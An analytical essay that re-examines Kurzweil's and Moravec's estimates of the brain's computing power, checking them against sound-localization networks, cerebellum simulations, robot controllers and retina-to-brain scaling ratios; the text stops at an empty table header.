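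The amount of computation the cochlea stage needs depends heavily on how it is programmed. In the late 1990s the Auditory Image Model, a detailed software model of the ear, took 10 to 100 seconds of workstation time to process each second of sound. If the workstation executed a few hundred million instructions per second, running the model in real time would have required between about 3 × 10^9 and 3 × 10^10 instructions per second. Arranging the filters in a chain, so that each works on the output of the one before, gives about three times as many frequency channels for the same computation as a common design with separate filters. A current model called CAR-FAC runs in real time as ordinary software, and Western Sydney University's *Modelling the Human Auditory System* shows its simulated auditory nerve responding to music. Models that follow the full physics of the cochlea are still too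 slow to run in real time, but researchers have trained neural networks that can imitate them at that speed.

Neural networks can now locate sounds too. In *CNN-based Robust Sound Source Localization with SRP-PHAT for the Extreme Edge*, Yin and Verhelst (2025) trimmed Cross3D, an existing network designed to cope with noise and echoes. Their version takes 8.59 milliseconds per frame of sound on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist's computer, and runs about seven times as fast as the original. The Pi can perform at most about 5 × 10^10 floating-point operations per second. The program would therefore need no more than half of Kurzweil's figure, even if it ran continuously and located the source 116 times per second.

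Other networks may need more. *Physics-Guided Variational Model for Unsupervised Sound Source Tracking* (2026) lists 41 billion multiply-accumulate operations for Cross3D and 159 billion for its own network. Each multiply-accumulate is one multiplication plus one addition, so if those counts are for one second of sound, the networks need between 8 × 10^10 and 3 × 10^11 operations per second, a range that includes Kurzweil's figure. If the counts are for a longer recording, the rate is proportionally lower. The networks took between 1% and 18% of the sound's duration to process it on the test computer.

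These programs suggest that 10^11 is about right or somewhat high. They don't establish what human-level localization requires, because they estimate the direction of a source from an array of microphones, while a person has two ears and must often pick out one source among several. An error of a factor of ten in either direction would matter less than the uncertainty about how much of the brain locates sounds.

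### Which neurons do the work

Kurzweil's 0.1% refers to "auditory cortex regions". If the whole brain has 86 billion neurons, the modern count, then 0.1% is 86 million neurons, and his estimate works out to about 1,200 calculations per second per neuron. But the parts of Watts's model that compute time and loudness differences represent nuclei in the brainstem, which are far smaller. Kurzweil's 2006 article also calls all 15 regions in a diagram of the auditory simulations "auditory cortex".

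Good counts of the human brainstem nuclei are scarce. *Immunocytochemical profiles of inferior colliculus neurons in the rat* gives about 350,000 neurons for the rat's inferior colliculus and about 400,000 for the human's, the latter based on a single five-month-old infant. For the earlier stages it gives only rat figures, which total about 63,000 neurons: 30,000 in the cochlear nuclei, 16,000 to 18,000 in the superior olivary complex and 15,000 to 18,000 in the lateral lemniscus, a relay on the way to the midbrain.

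Rats are an imperfect stand-in for humans, in whom the medial superior olive is well developed and the lateral one is relatively small, according to *The Efferent System or Olivocochlear Function Bundle*. Farid, Lukyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *Individual variability in the nuclei of the human superior olivary complex*, examined 12 human brainstems and could not consistently find a distinct lateral nucleus with a standard cell stain. The medial nucleus was present in every brain, as a column of cells only one to three neurons wide and about 5 millimetres long, which is too small to hold anything like 86 million neurons.

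Cell counts rise from about 3,000 at the cochlea to 10 million in the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to receive the signal, according to a lecture by Cariani, Oxenham and Tramo in *The Auditory System*. *Stereological study of pyramidal neurons in the human superior temporal gyrus* (2020) found an average of 91 million pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells, in a neighbouring area that handles later stages of hearing. The auditory cortex as a whole covers 8% of the cortical surface, according to Gil-Loyzaga in *Auditory cortex*. If its neurons are packed about as densely as the cortical average, it contains about 1.3 billion of the cortex's 16 billion neurons.

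The table divides 10^11 calculations per second among each of these groups.

| Neurons assumed to do the job | Number | Share of the brain's neurons | Calculations per neuron per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclei below the midbrain (rat counts) | 63,000 | 0.00007% | 1,600,000 |
| The same plus the human inferior colliculus | 460,000 | 0.0005% | 220,000 |
| Primary auditory cortex | 10 million | 0.01% | 10,000 |
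| Kurzweil's 0.1% | 86 million | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| Pyramidal neurons in the neighbouring area | 91 million | 0.1% | 1,100 |
| Whole auditory cortex | 1.3 billion | 1.5% | 80 |

Some of the counts may cover only one side of the brain, but doubling them would make little difference because the values in the last column span a factor of 20,000. Kurzweil's share is reasonable for a substantial piece of auditory cortex, but about 200 times too large for the brainstem and midbrain nuclei that Watts's localization stages imitate.

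The need for precise timing plausibly explains why the brainstem estimate has so many operations per second for each neuron. A program that tracks time in steps of 10 microseconds goes through 100,000 steps per second, so one or two operations per step for each neuron already gives 100,000 to 200,000 per second. Few neurons elsewhere need such precise timing, so multiplying the brainstem's figure per neuron by the number of neurons in the whole brain would overestimate the total.

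Counting the whole auditory cortex creates the opposite problem. Most of its neurons do something other than work out direction, so 80 calculations per second covers only a small part of what each one does. Michigan State University's *Auditory System* describes the primary auditory cortex as arranged in strips by frequency, with no separate area for location whose neurons could be counted. The amount of tissue to count for localization lies somewhere between the brainstem nuclei and the full auditory cortex, and anatomy alone can't narrow it down.

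### The rest of hearing

Locating a sound is one of the simpler things the auditory system does. Watts lists other tasks that involve the cortex, including separating mixed sounds, understanding speech in noise, recognizing who is speaking and responding emotionally to music. A program that located every source to within a degree would not show how much computing power these tasks need. Speech recognition systems are a better guide for some of them.

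By neuron count, the inferior colliculus is nearly as large in a rat as in a person, and rats can locate sounds but can't follow a conversation. Most of the computation needed to understand speech therefore probably happens beyond the nuclei whose work the localization programs reproduce. Watts's own 2008 slides put the whole brain at about 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times what Kurzweil derived from the localization figure.

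## Movement: the cerebellum and robot control

Kurzweil's last estimate from a single brain region is based on the cerebellum. He cites a University of Texas simulation of 10^4 neurons that needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or about 10^4 per neuron. For a brain of 10^11 neurons, that gives 10^15 calculations per second, ten times his estimate from hearing.

The Texas simulation copies a brain region's cells, unlike the programs behind the retina and hearing estimates, which reproduce only what a region does. The amount of computing the simulation uses therefore doesn't directly show how much the region's job requires. Robots are a better guide, because engineers can work out how much computing a machine uses to walk or balance.

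### A circuit repeated billions of times

The cerebellum adjusts the timing and force of movements and learns from mistakes. *Neural Network Model of the Cerebellum* (Buonomano and Mauk, 1994) reports that an animal with damage to the cerebellum's outer layer can still blink at a signal it has learned, but it blinks at the wrong moment. Kurzweil's example of a cerebellar skill is a child catching a fly ball. The child learns a direct link between how the ball moves across the visual field and how to move the arms and legs, instead of solving the differential equations needed to calculate the ball's path.

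The human cerebellum holds about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total, according to the figures used in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020). Nearly all are granule cells, the smallest neurons in the brain. They belong to a circuit with only a few types of cell, which repeats with little variation across the cerebellum.

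Signals enter the circuit by two routes, one of which is the mossy fibres. These carry information about the current situation, such as the position of a limb, a command from the motor cortex or a sound. Each granule cell receives input from about four mossy fibres, so it responds to a particular combination of signals. Granule cells send their output to the much larger Purkinje cells. Li, Hausknecht and colleagues (2012), in *Using a million cell simulation of the cerebellum*, give 80,000 granule inputs for each Purkinje cell, and Kurzweil gives about 200,000 inputs in all.

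The other route carries error signals. Each Purkinje cell receives a single climbing fibre, which fires when something goes wrong, such as a puff of air hitting an open eye. This weakens the Purkinje cell's synapses from granule cells that were active just before. Purkinje cells inhibit the deep nuclei, which send out the cerebellum's commands, so when the same situation recurs, the Purkinje cell fires less, the nucleus fires more and the eyelid closes in time. David Marr and James Albus proposed the core of this theory around 1970.

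### The blink that the Texas model learned

Michael Mauk's group at the University of Texas tested its simulations on eyelid conditioning. An animal hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on the eye. After many repetitions, it learns to blink in response to the tone, with the blink timed so that the lid is shut when the puff arrives. The tone stays the same throughout, so the puzzle is how the circuit measures the delay.

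Buonomano and Mauk proposed an answer and built a network to test it, with 10,000 granule cells, 900 Golgi cells, 500 mossy fibres and one Purkinje cell. Granule cells excite the Golgi cells, which then silence other granule cells. As a result, the number of active granule cells stays roughly constant during the tone, but a different set is active at each moment. To train the network, they cut the Purkinje cell's connections from the granule cells that had fired at least three times between 200 and 205 milliseconds after the tone began. When they played the tone again, the Purkinje cell's activity dipped at about 200 milliseconds, which is when the eyelid should close. But the timing was fragile, and altering the activity of five granule cells partway through a tone weakened the response.

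Kurzweil's notes cite a later version of the model, which Medina, Garcia and colleagues (2000) used in *Timing Mechanisms in the Cerebellum* to study the same behaviour. Kurzweil counts 10,000 granule cells, 900 Golgi cells, 500 mossy fibres, 20 Purkinje cells, 6 nucleus cells and 300,000 synapses, though Li and colleagues give 12,000 granule cells. This version learned the blink and unlearned it when the tone came repeatedly without the puff. Removing parts of the simulated circuit had effects similar to those of real lesions in rabbits. The group had tuned many parameters to get a reasonable match, which makes it less impressive, but Li and colleagues report that experiments also confirmed new predictions from the model.

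However, the 1994 network did not have the same proportions of cells as a real piece of cerebellum. The cerebellum has about 5,000 granule cells for every Golgi cell, while the network had 11 for every Golgi cell. Keeping the true ratio would have left only two Golgi cells, too few for the feedback to work.

### Where 10,000 calculations per neuron comes from

Kurzweil gives no derivation or reference for the figure of 10^8, but the model's equations suggest one. For each cell the program keeps track of a voltage, one or two synaptic currents and a firing threshold. Updating them takes roughly 10 to 20 additions and multiplications. The group's later program did this once per simulated millisecond. At the low end, that gives:

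10^4 neurons × 10 operations × 1,000 steps per second = 10^8 operations per second

If this is where the number came from, it reflects how detailed the researchers made their equations and how short they made their time steps. Steps of a tenth of a millisecond would raise it to 10^5 per neuron, and a neuron model with separate branches would raise it further. A network with the same equations would have needed just as much computation if it had learned nothing, so the number doesn't depend on the blink.

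The cerebellum figure is a structural estimate, although Kurzweil presents it, alongside those from the retina and hearing, as the computing power needed to reproduce a region's function. He comes close to calling it structural later in the book, where he contrasts Watts's software with the cerebellum model because only the cerebellum model reproduces individual neurons and connections.

Most of that computation also goes into cells that are not firing at the time. Yamaura and colleagues compile recordings from resting rodents in which granule cells fire between 0.12 and 1.9 times per second. At these rates, if a program updates each cell 1,000 times per second, more than 99% of the updates produce no spike.

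### From ten thousand neurons to 68 billion

In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) said that the cerebellum simulation "can easily be scaled up". Researchers have since made such models much larger, with mixed results.

Li and colleagues expanded the Texas model to just over a million granule cells. Simulating five seconds of activity took about 600 seconds on a single processor core and nine seconds on a graphics card, the GTX 580. The main obstacle was moving data. Each granule cell needed 128 bytes, and the program had to go through every cell each millisecond, so running in real time would take 128 gigabytes per second of memory traffic. The hundredfold increase in cells improved the network's learning of delays only slightly. It learned a one-second delay more reliably than the smaller network but still failed at 1.15 and 1.5 seconds, which rabbits can learn.

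In 2020, Yamaura and colleagues simulated a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The simulation used all 82,944 processors of Japan's K supercomputer and took 578 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The same group had earlier run a model the size of a cat's cerebellum, with a billion neurons, in real time on the Shoubu supercomputer.

The last column of the table shows how much peak hardware capacity each model would need per neuron to keep up with real time.

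| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Time to simulate one second | Peak FLOP/s per neuron for real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1 million | 1 graphics card | 1.8 seconds | 3 × 10^6 |
| Cat-scale model | 1 billion | 1,024 processors | About 1 second | 3 × 10^6 |
| Yamaura and colleagues | 68 billion | 82,944 processors | 578 seconds | 10^8 |

At Kurzweil's 10^4 calculations per neuron, a human cerebellum would need about 7 × 10^14 operations per second. The K computer had a peak speed of 1.13 × 10^16, so it should have run the model 16 times faster than real time. It ran more than 9,000 times slower than that. The time step of a tenth of a millisecond accounts for a factor of ten. Much of the rest is probably idle capacity, because processors reach their peak speed only when data arrive fast enough. Exchanging spikes between processors took 202 of the 578 seconds. The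 table therefore overstates the arithmetic these models need, perhaps by a factor of a hundred or more.

Yamaura and colleagues expected the K computer's successor, Fugaku, to run the model in real time. Fugaku was to have about 100 times the K computer's capability, but a hundredfold speedup alone would leave the simulation about six times too slow, so the program would also have to become more efficient.

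The human-scale model also lacked the cerebellum's best-known ability, learning, because its software had no rule for changing the strength of synapses. The researchers tested it on a reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene. They fed in a signal that rose and fell with the scene's motion, and the simulated Purkinje cells' firing rates varied within the range recorded in animals by other researchers. The simulated Golgi cells fired far too rarely, once every ten seconds at rest, compared with 2 to 25 times per second in rodents.

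Adding learning would make the slow speed a more serious problem, because this reflex takes hours or days to adapt. Smaller models can simulate that adaptation. Gosui and Yamazaki (2016), in *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model*, ran more than a million neurons in real time on four graphics processors and simulated five days of it.

### Copying the cells and doing the job

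A standard exercise in control engineering shows that making simulated cells fire like real ones can take far more computation than doing the task those cells perform. In the exercise, a pole is hinged to a cart, and a controller must push the cart left or right to keep the pole upright without letting the cart run off the track.

Hausknecht, Li and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Capabilities of a Simulated Cerebellum*, gave this task to the million-cell Texas model, which learned to balance the pole perfectly within eight attempts. At 10 operations per cell per millisecond, the model needs at least 10^10 operations per second. A textbook controller multiplies the pole's angle, the cart's position and the speed of each by four fixed numbers and adds the results. That takes seven operations, or 7,000 per second if it runs every millisecond, which is less than a millionth of what the simulation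 needs.

The comparison is biased towards the textbook controller, because an engineer who knows the physics has to choose its four numbers, while the simulated cerebellum learned its own solution. Hausknecht and colleagues also tried a simple learning program using a method that Albus had based on the cerebellum. It too would need very little computation to run, but it took nearly a thousand attempts to learn. The extra cells may therefore speed up learning, which a comparison of the computation needed to run each controller would miss. The simulation also had help, because the researchers decided how to present the pole's angle to the mossy fibres and sent it frequent error signals while the pole was still up.

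The simulated cerebellum did badly when the error signal came late, because it couldn't tell which earlier action had caused the failure. Hausknecht and colleagues considered this consistent with the view that the basal ganglia handle learning from delayed rewards. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning* (2025) instead treats the cerebellar circuit as learning from reward and punishment, and it too uses the conditioned blink as a test. A functional estimate for the whole cerebellum would require agreement on what it does, and researchers are further from that than they are for the retina.

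R&D World reports that one group put a simulated cerebellum into a robot that learned to hit a ball from a toy pitching machine. An ordinary processor took 98 seconds to simulate one second, and graphics processors ran the simulation about 100 times faster. Hausknecht and colleagues point out that this is the same kind of task as the eyelid task, because the robot learned only when to swing. The young outfielder in Kurzweil's example also has to work out where to run.

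### Moravec's ladder of animals

Moravec compared robots with whole animals. He rated an insect at 1 MIPS, a guppy at 1,000, a lizard at several thousand, a mouse at 100,000, a monkey at several million and a person at 100 million. In *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that lizard-level robots would follow fixed programs, mouse-level robots would learn from reward and punishment, and monkey-level robots would rehearse actions in simulation before trying them.

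By this measure, research robots spent three decades at the level of insects. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, explains that computers became cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but researchers' budgets for them shrank just as fast, so a typical AI program still had about 1 MIPS. In 2004 Moravec wrote that his company, Seegrid, was building vehicles that steered themselves by sight with about a billion operations per second, "about the brainpower of a guppy by my numbers". (Kurzweil was an investor in Seegrid and sat on its board, another link between the people behind these estimates.)

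The guppy comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds because it rests mostly on the weight of the fish's brain. If 1.5 kilograms of brain is equivalent to 100 million MIPS, then 1,000 MIPS is equivalent to 15 milligrams, about the weight of a guppy's brain. A computer with that rating should also be able to mimic a guppy's behaviour, but the warehouse vehicle only finds its way around, while a guppy also finds food, avoids predators and courts mates. The vehicle showed that a billion operations per second are enough for one kind of navigation, which is little evidence that they are enough for everything else a guppy does.

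### What robots use now

Robots of 2025 and 2026 can carry far more computing power. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in August 2025, has a rated peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, assuming four-bit numbers and networks in which half the connections are zero. With eight-bit numbers and networks without those zeros, the peak is about 5 × 10^14, still five times Moravec's figure for a human brain.

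Moving the body takes only a small part of this. A common type of controller for a four-legged robot is a network with 235 inputs, three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and 12 outputs, one for each motor. It has about 286,000 connections. Each takes a multiplication and an addition, and the network runs 50 times per second:

286,000 × 2 × 50 ≈ 3 × 10^7 operations per second

That is 30 MIPS, between Moravec's estimates for an insect and a guppy. This is enough for a robot to walk over rough ground if it has a map of the terrain around its feet, but making that map from camera images takes much more computing power.

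Humanoid robots show the same division. In January 2026 the American company Figure described a network of 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that controls its robot's balance and whole-body movement 1,000 times per second. Using each parameter once per run takes 2 × 10^10 operations per second. The robot's network for interpreting images and spoken instructions, which Figure introduced in 2025, has 7 billion parameters and runs about eight times per second. It must process each image in pieces, and at 300 pieces per run it needs about 3 × 10^13 operations per second, more than a thousand times as many as the movement network.

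| Moravec's animal rating, or robot system | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Insect | 10^6 |
| Controller for a four-legged robot | 3 × 10^7 |
| Guppy, and Seegrid's vehicles in 2004 | 10^9 |
| Lizard | About 5 × 10^9 |
| Figure's whole-body movement network | 2 × 10^10 |
| Mouse | 10^11 |
| Monkey | About 5 × 10^12 |
| Figure's network for images and instructions | About 3 × 10^13 |
| Human | 10^14 |
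| Jetson Thor, eight-bit peak | 5 × 10^14 |

Robots' abilities don't follow the ranking of animals by computing power, so a single scale can't capture how robots and animals differ. In April 2025 the fastest humanoid in a Beijing half-marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes, and most of the entrants didn't finish. A year later the winning robot took about 50 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance. Figure's robot can unload and reload a dishwasher without a person controlling it, which no monkey does. But a mouse can climb, dig, handle unfamiliar food and escape from a cat without anyone having trained it for the particular house it lives in.

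The movement figures suggest that Kurzweil's 10^4 calculations per neuron is far too high an estimate of what controlling a body requires. Applied to the cerebellum alone, it gives 35,000 times the computation of Figure's movement network. Some of that gap comes from work the robot doesn't do. A person has about 600 muscles, while a humanoid robot has a few dozen motors. The cerebellum also keeps learning throughout life and seems to contribute to language and tool use. But having 20 times as many moving parts would explain only a small part of the gap, unless the computation needed rises much faster than the number of parts.

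### Cheap to run, harder to learn

Training a robot's walking controller takes far more computation than using it. A standard way to train the four-legged robot's controller is to simulate 4,096 robots at once on a graphics card and reward those that move as intended. In about 20 minutes they accumulate some 150 million steps of experience, which would take a single robot 34 days. If the card performs 10^13 operations per second throughout, training takes about 10^16 operations, as many as the finished controller would use in more than ten years of walking.

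Walking is no longer hard to learn once engineers have a good simulator and a suitable reward, since it takes only twenty minutes. Handling objects remains harder to teach because simulators are less accurate about how cloth folds or a wet plate slips, and because the robot has to recognize what it is holding. Figure trained the first version of its system on about 500 hours of people operating robots by remote control.

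Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that perception and movement seem easy to people only because evolution perfected them over hundreds of millions of years. On that view, evolution did much of the learning in advance. An estimate of the brain's operations per second doesn't include that learning, just as the 30 MIPS needed to run a walking controller doesn't include the 10^16 operations it took to produce it.

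Much of the cerebellum may be there to store skills, which would help explain why it has so many neurons if movement takes so little computation. In the theory of Marr and Albus, granule cells give each situation its own pattern of activity, so that Purkinje cells can learn a different response to each one. More granule cells let the circuit distinguish more situations. A computer could store more skills by adding memory, without running any faster.

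## Scaling from one region to the whole brain

Moravec's figure for the whole brain depends mostly on the scaling ratio of 100,000, which has much less evidence behind it than the 10^9 instructions per second for the retina. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he calls this scaling step a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

### How 10^9 became 10^13 and then 10^14

From the same retina figure, Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10^13 instructions per second in *Mind Children* (1988) and 10^14 in a 1998 paper. In 2004, he explained that he had first scaled by neuron count and later switched to volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Scaling by volume gives larger neurons more weight, so the brain-to-retina ratio rose from 10,000 to 100,000.

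A plain neuron count doesn't give 10,000, however. The retina has about 10^8 neurons and the brain about 10^11, which makes the ratio 1,000:

10^9 instructions per second × 1,000 = 10^12 instructions per second

Moravec probably chose 10,000 as a compromise between the neuron ratio of 1,000 and the volume ratio of 100,000, since it is halfway between them in powers of ten. *Mind Children* also describes the retina's neurons as "smaller and more tightly packed than average", in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. Moravec therefore had a reason in 1988 to go above the neuron ratio, even though his 2004 summary mentions only neurons.

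Counting only the retinal cells whose work a robot vision program replaces justifies a ratio near 10,000 better than splitting the difference does. About 100 million of the retina's roughly 110 million cells are light receptors. The program starts from pixel values that a camera has already measured, so its 100 instructions per detection replace only the work of the 11 million cells that come after the receptors. Dividing the brain's 86 billion neurons by 11 million gives a ratio of about 8,000 and a total of 8 × 10^12. Carlsmith makes a similar allowance by letting the neuron ratio range from 1,000 to 10,000, and notes Baccus's suggestion that for bright light it might make more sense to count only the 5 million cones.

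### Merkle's range

Merkle also scaled by neuron count, but allowed for how poorly anybody knew the count in 1989. His textbook gave 10^8 nerve cells for the retina and anywhere from 10^10 to 10^12 for the brain, so the brain was between 100 and 10,000 times as large. Merkle's figure for the retina was 10^10 analog adds per second:

10^10 × 100 = 10^12

10^10 × 10,000 = 10^14

This scaling produces the classic range. The range's entire width comes from uncertainty about the number of neurons, because Merkle used a single value for every other quantity.

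Anatomists have since removed most of that uncertainty. The count of 86 billion comes from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71, and a second method supports it. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports counts from sampled sections of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, in four Danish people. These counts fell towards the lower end of the normal range. Counts for the cortex alone agree less well. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies that averaged 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others. But a factor of two is small compared with the factor of 100 that Merkle had to allow.

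With 86 billion neurons, Merkle's method gives a ratio of 860 and a total of about 9 × 10^12. Anyone who still quotes a range of 10^12 to 10^14 needs a different reason for its width, such as doubt about the retina figure or about whether a retinal neuron does as much computation as one elsewhere.

Merkle considered his range to be "in good agreement" with *Mind Children*. The totals agree only because two differences cancel. Merkle's retina figure was ten times Moravec's, but the middle of his range of ratios, 1,000, was a tenth of Moravec's 10,000.

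### Measuring the retina

Moravec's 1998 ratio of 100,000 between the brain and the retina depends on the retina's volume. He describes the retina as "less than a centimeter square" and half a millimetre thick, and the brain as 1,500 cubic centimetres. A retina a full centimetre square would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain 30,000 times as large. To get 100,000, the retina has to be about 5.5 millimetres on each side, or 30 square millimetres.

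A real human retina covers about 1,000 square millimetres. The inside of an eyeball is about 22 millimetres across, so its surface is about 1,500 square millimetres, and the retina lines roughly two-thirds of it. At Moravec's thickness of half a millimetre, the retina's volume is 0.5 cubic centimetres. This lowers the ratio of brain volume to retina volume to 3,000 and the whole-brain total to 3 × 10^12.

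Moravec later described the comparison differently. In a passage from around 2008, which the Foresight Institute quotes, he wrote that the brain is 75,000 times heavier than the 0.02 grams of "processing circuitry in the retina". Kurzweil used the same two numbers in 2005 and explained that only a fifth of the retina's depth processes the image, while the rest captures it. Leaving out the receptors is reasonable, since the program doesn't do their work, but the area is still too small. A fifth of the retina's half-millimetre depth is 0.1 millimetres, and a layer that thick over 1,000 square millimetres weighs about 0.1 grams, five times Moravec's figure.

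Carlsmith also cites Sarpeshkar, who gives the retina an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres. That area is too large, because the whole surface of an eyeball 24 millimetres across is only about 1,800 square millimetres. Sarpeshkar's thickness is more plausible as an average than Moravec's half a millimetre.

| Retina used in the calculation | Volume in cubic centimetres | Brain's volume divided by retina's | Total from 10^9 instructions per second |
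|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's 1998 ratio | 0.015 | 100,000 | 10^14 |
| Moravec's later weight of 0.02 grams | 0.02 | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| 1,000 mm², processing layers 0.1 mm thick | 0.1 | 15,000 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| 1,000 mm², whole retina 0.16 mm thick | 0.16 | 9,400 | 9 × 10^12 |
| Sarpeshkar's 2,500 mm², 0.16 mm thick | 0.4 | 3,750 | 4 × 10^12 |
| 1,000 mm², whole retina 0.5 mm thick | 0.5 | 3,000 | 3 × 10^12 |

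The combination most favourable to Moravec uses the correct area, Sarpeshkar's thin retina and only a fifth of its depth. It gives a ratio of about 47,000, still less than half of his. Counting only the central patch, where ganglion cells are densest, could justify the small area, but the 10^9 instructions would then have to be reduced too, because the million fibres of the optic nerve come from the whole retina.

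With a realistic area, scaling by volume gives about 10^13, the same as *Mind Children*, so the tenfold increase of 1998 disappears. Scaling by neuron count without the receptors gives nearly the same answer. The correction also lowers Moravec's ratings of animals, which assumed about 50,000 MIPS per gram of brain. If the retina's processing layers weigh 0.1 grams, the rate is 10,000 MIPS per gram, and the rating for a goldfish with a 0.1-gram brain falls from 5,000 MIPS to 1,000.

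The classic range of 10^12 to 10^14 still holds after these corrections. Multiplying 10^9 to 10^10 for the retina by a ratio of 1,000 to 15,000 gives 10^12 to 1.5 × 10^14. Reaching Moravec's preferred value, at the top of the range, now requires Merkle's higher figure for the retina.

### Sandberg's objection and Moravec's reply

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Anders Sandberg objected to Moravec's use of volume to scale from the retina to the whole brain. He doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, because it is highly optimized for one purpose and has a repetitive structure. It also has to be flat to catch an image, which lengthens the connections between its cells. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, which Sandberg thought could have significantly more computing power. He argued that the two tissues differ too much in structure to be compared by volume,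 and that neuron count is a better guide. He took the brain to have 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina.

Sandberg then made a slip. He concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be ten to a hundred times too small, but a smaller ratio lowers the total:

1,000 MIPS × 1,000 to 10,000 = 1 million to 10 million MIPS

By Sandberg's ratio, Moravec's figure was ten to a hundred times too large. Sandberg's point about the cortex raises the estimate, but it concerns how much computing each piece of tissue does, and he did not quantify it. His separate estimate, based on counting columns of cortical cells, was higher than Moravec's. Moravec's reply addressed the principle but did not mention the slip.

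Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical and wrote that he would have used another structure if he had known of convincing programs that did the same work. But he held that volume, or mass, is a far better basis than neuron count. He argued that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, using the same materials and energy. Natural selection should therefore favour the most effective computation per unit of volume, whether that takes many neurons or few. He suggested, for example, that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might match 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. Synapse count would not be the right measure in this example either, since the 50 small neurons have only 2,500 synapses in total.

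The argument gives a good reason to distrust a count of neurons, since a tiny granule cell with four inputs is unlikely to do as much as a Purkinje cell with 80,000 or more. It is a weaker reason to trust volume. Natural selection favors tissue whose value for survival justifies the resources it uses, and tissue can be valuable without computing much. The brainstem circuits that control breathing, for example, justify the energy they use however simple their function is. Even if selection depended only on computation, it would balance the benefit of adding a little more tissue in one region against the benefit of adding a little more in another, which doesn't mean that the average gram of retina computes as much as the average gram of cortex.

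Equal volumes of brain tissue don't use equal amounts of energy either. Carlsmith cites evidence that a gram of cerebral cortex uses more energy than a gram of cerebellar cortex. Much of the brain's volume is also white matter, the insulated axons that connect distant regions. The retina has almost none, because insulation would block the light. If white matter carries signals without doing much computing, scaling by total volume overestimates the brain's computing power, though probably by less than a factor of two.

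Moravec didn't know whether scaling up from the retina made his estimate for the whole brain too high or too low. Vision matters a great deal for survival and the retina has to be thin enough for light to pass through, so natural selection may have packed more computation into it than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make the estimate too high. But tissue elsewhere doesn't have to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs and would make the estimate too low.

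### Synapses and energy

Scaling by synapses raises the total. Carlsmith uses Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion synapses in the retina, though he couldn't trace its origin, and compares it with 10^14 to 10^15 in the brain. Multiplying Moravec's retina figure by this ratio of 100,000 to 1 million gives 10^14 to 10^15 instructions per second for the whole brain, or about one per synapse. The method depends on retinal neurons having only about ten synapses each, when neurons elsewhere usually have a thousand or more. If the retinal count is too low, the whole-brain figure is too high by the same factor.

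Energy use suggests the opposite. Carlsmith, again relying on Sarpeshkar, estimates that the brain uses 4,000 times as much energy as the retina, for a total of 4 × 10^12. But Sarpeshkar calculated the retina's energy use from its weight, which he based on an impossible area of 2,500 square millimetres. With an area of 1,000 square millimetres, the retina's weight and energy use are two-fifths as large, so the ratio rises to about 10,000 and the total to 10^13. This does not independently confirm the result from volume, since both depend on the same weight.

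### How far the retina resembles other tissue

None of these ratios corrects for differences in what the tissue does, and Carlsmith lists several. The retina probably changes less with experience than the cortex, though Chichilnisky thinks this is a difference of degree. Retinal cells also have fewer connections. Signals mostly run one way through the retina, while the cortex has many loops, and Baccus thought this might be the trickiest difference. Some of the complicated processing found in the branches of large cortical neurons may not occur in the same form in the retina.

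These differences don't clearly show that the brain needs more computation per gram or per neuron. A loop reuses earlier results, which doesn't necessarily add computation to each step. Learning does add computation, but the learning rules that several of Carlsmith's experts favoured would only about double the amount needed to run a network. Nobody knows which rule the brain uses, so learning could add more.

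Several retina specialists were fairly sympathetic to the extrapolation. Meister didn't think the retina was especially simple compared with other neural circuits, since its cells are about as varied and it probably uses almost every known neurotransmitter. In a 2019 analysis that Carlsmith reviews, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, presumed that typical brain tissue has less activity available for a task, per unit of volume, than a retina in use. If so, scaling by volume overestimates the total.

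Retina specialists may be inclined to see the retina as representative of the brain, and cortex specialists might disagree. But the retina specialists' view is some evidence against the assumption that a peripheral organ must be simpler than the rest. The evidence doesn't justify a correction in either direction, which leaves an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of ten each way, on top of the uncertainty about the ratio.

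### Three regions on one scale

If every part of the brain did about the same amount of computing per neuron, estimates from different regions would agree. Kurzweil gets totals between 10^14 and 10^15 from vision, hearing and the cerebellum, and argues that their similarity corroborates the method. But he used two different methods, scaling the retina estimate by weight and the other two by neuron count.

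Most of the agreement disappears when all three estimates are scaled by neuron count. Moravec's 10^9 instructions per second, divided among the retina's 10^8 neurons, is 10 per neuron. Kurzweil's 10^11 for locating sounds, divided among 0.1% of the brain's neurons, or 10^8, is 1,000 per neuron. The Texas cerebellum model comes to 10,000 per neuron. For a brain of 10^11 neurons, the totals are 10^12, 10^14 and 10^15, which differ by up to a factor of a thousand instead of Kurzweil's factor of ten. Leaving out the retina's receptors raises the retina-based total to about 10^13, still a factor of a hundred below the highest.

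To repeat the comparison by mass, we need to know how densely neurons are packed in each region. The counts by Azevedo and colleagues show how much this density varies. Their figure for the cortex includes the white matter beneath it.

| Part of the brain | Neurons | Share of neurons | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
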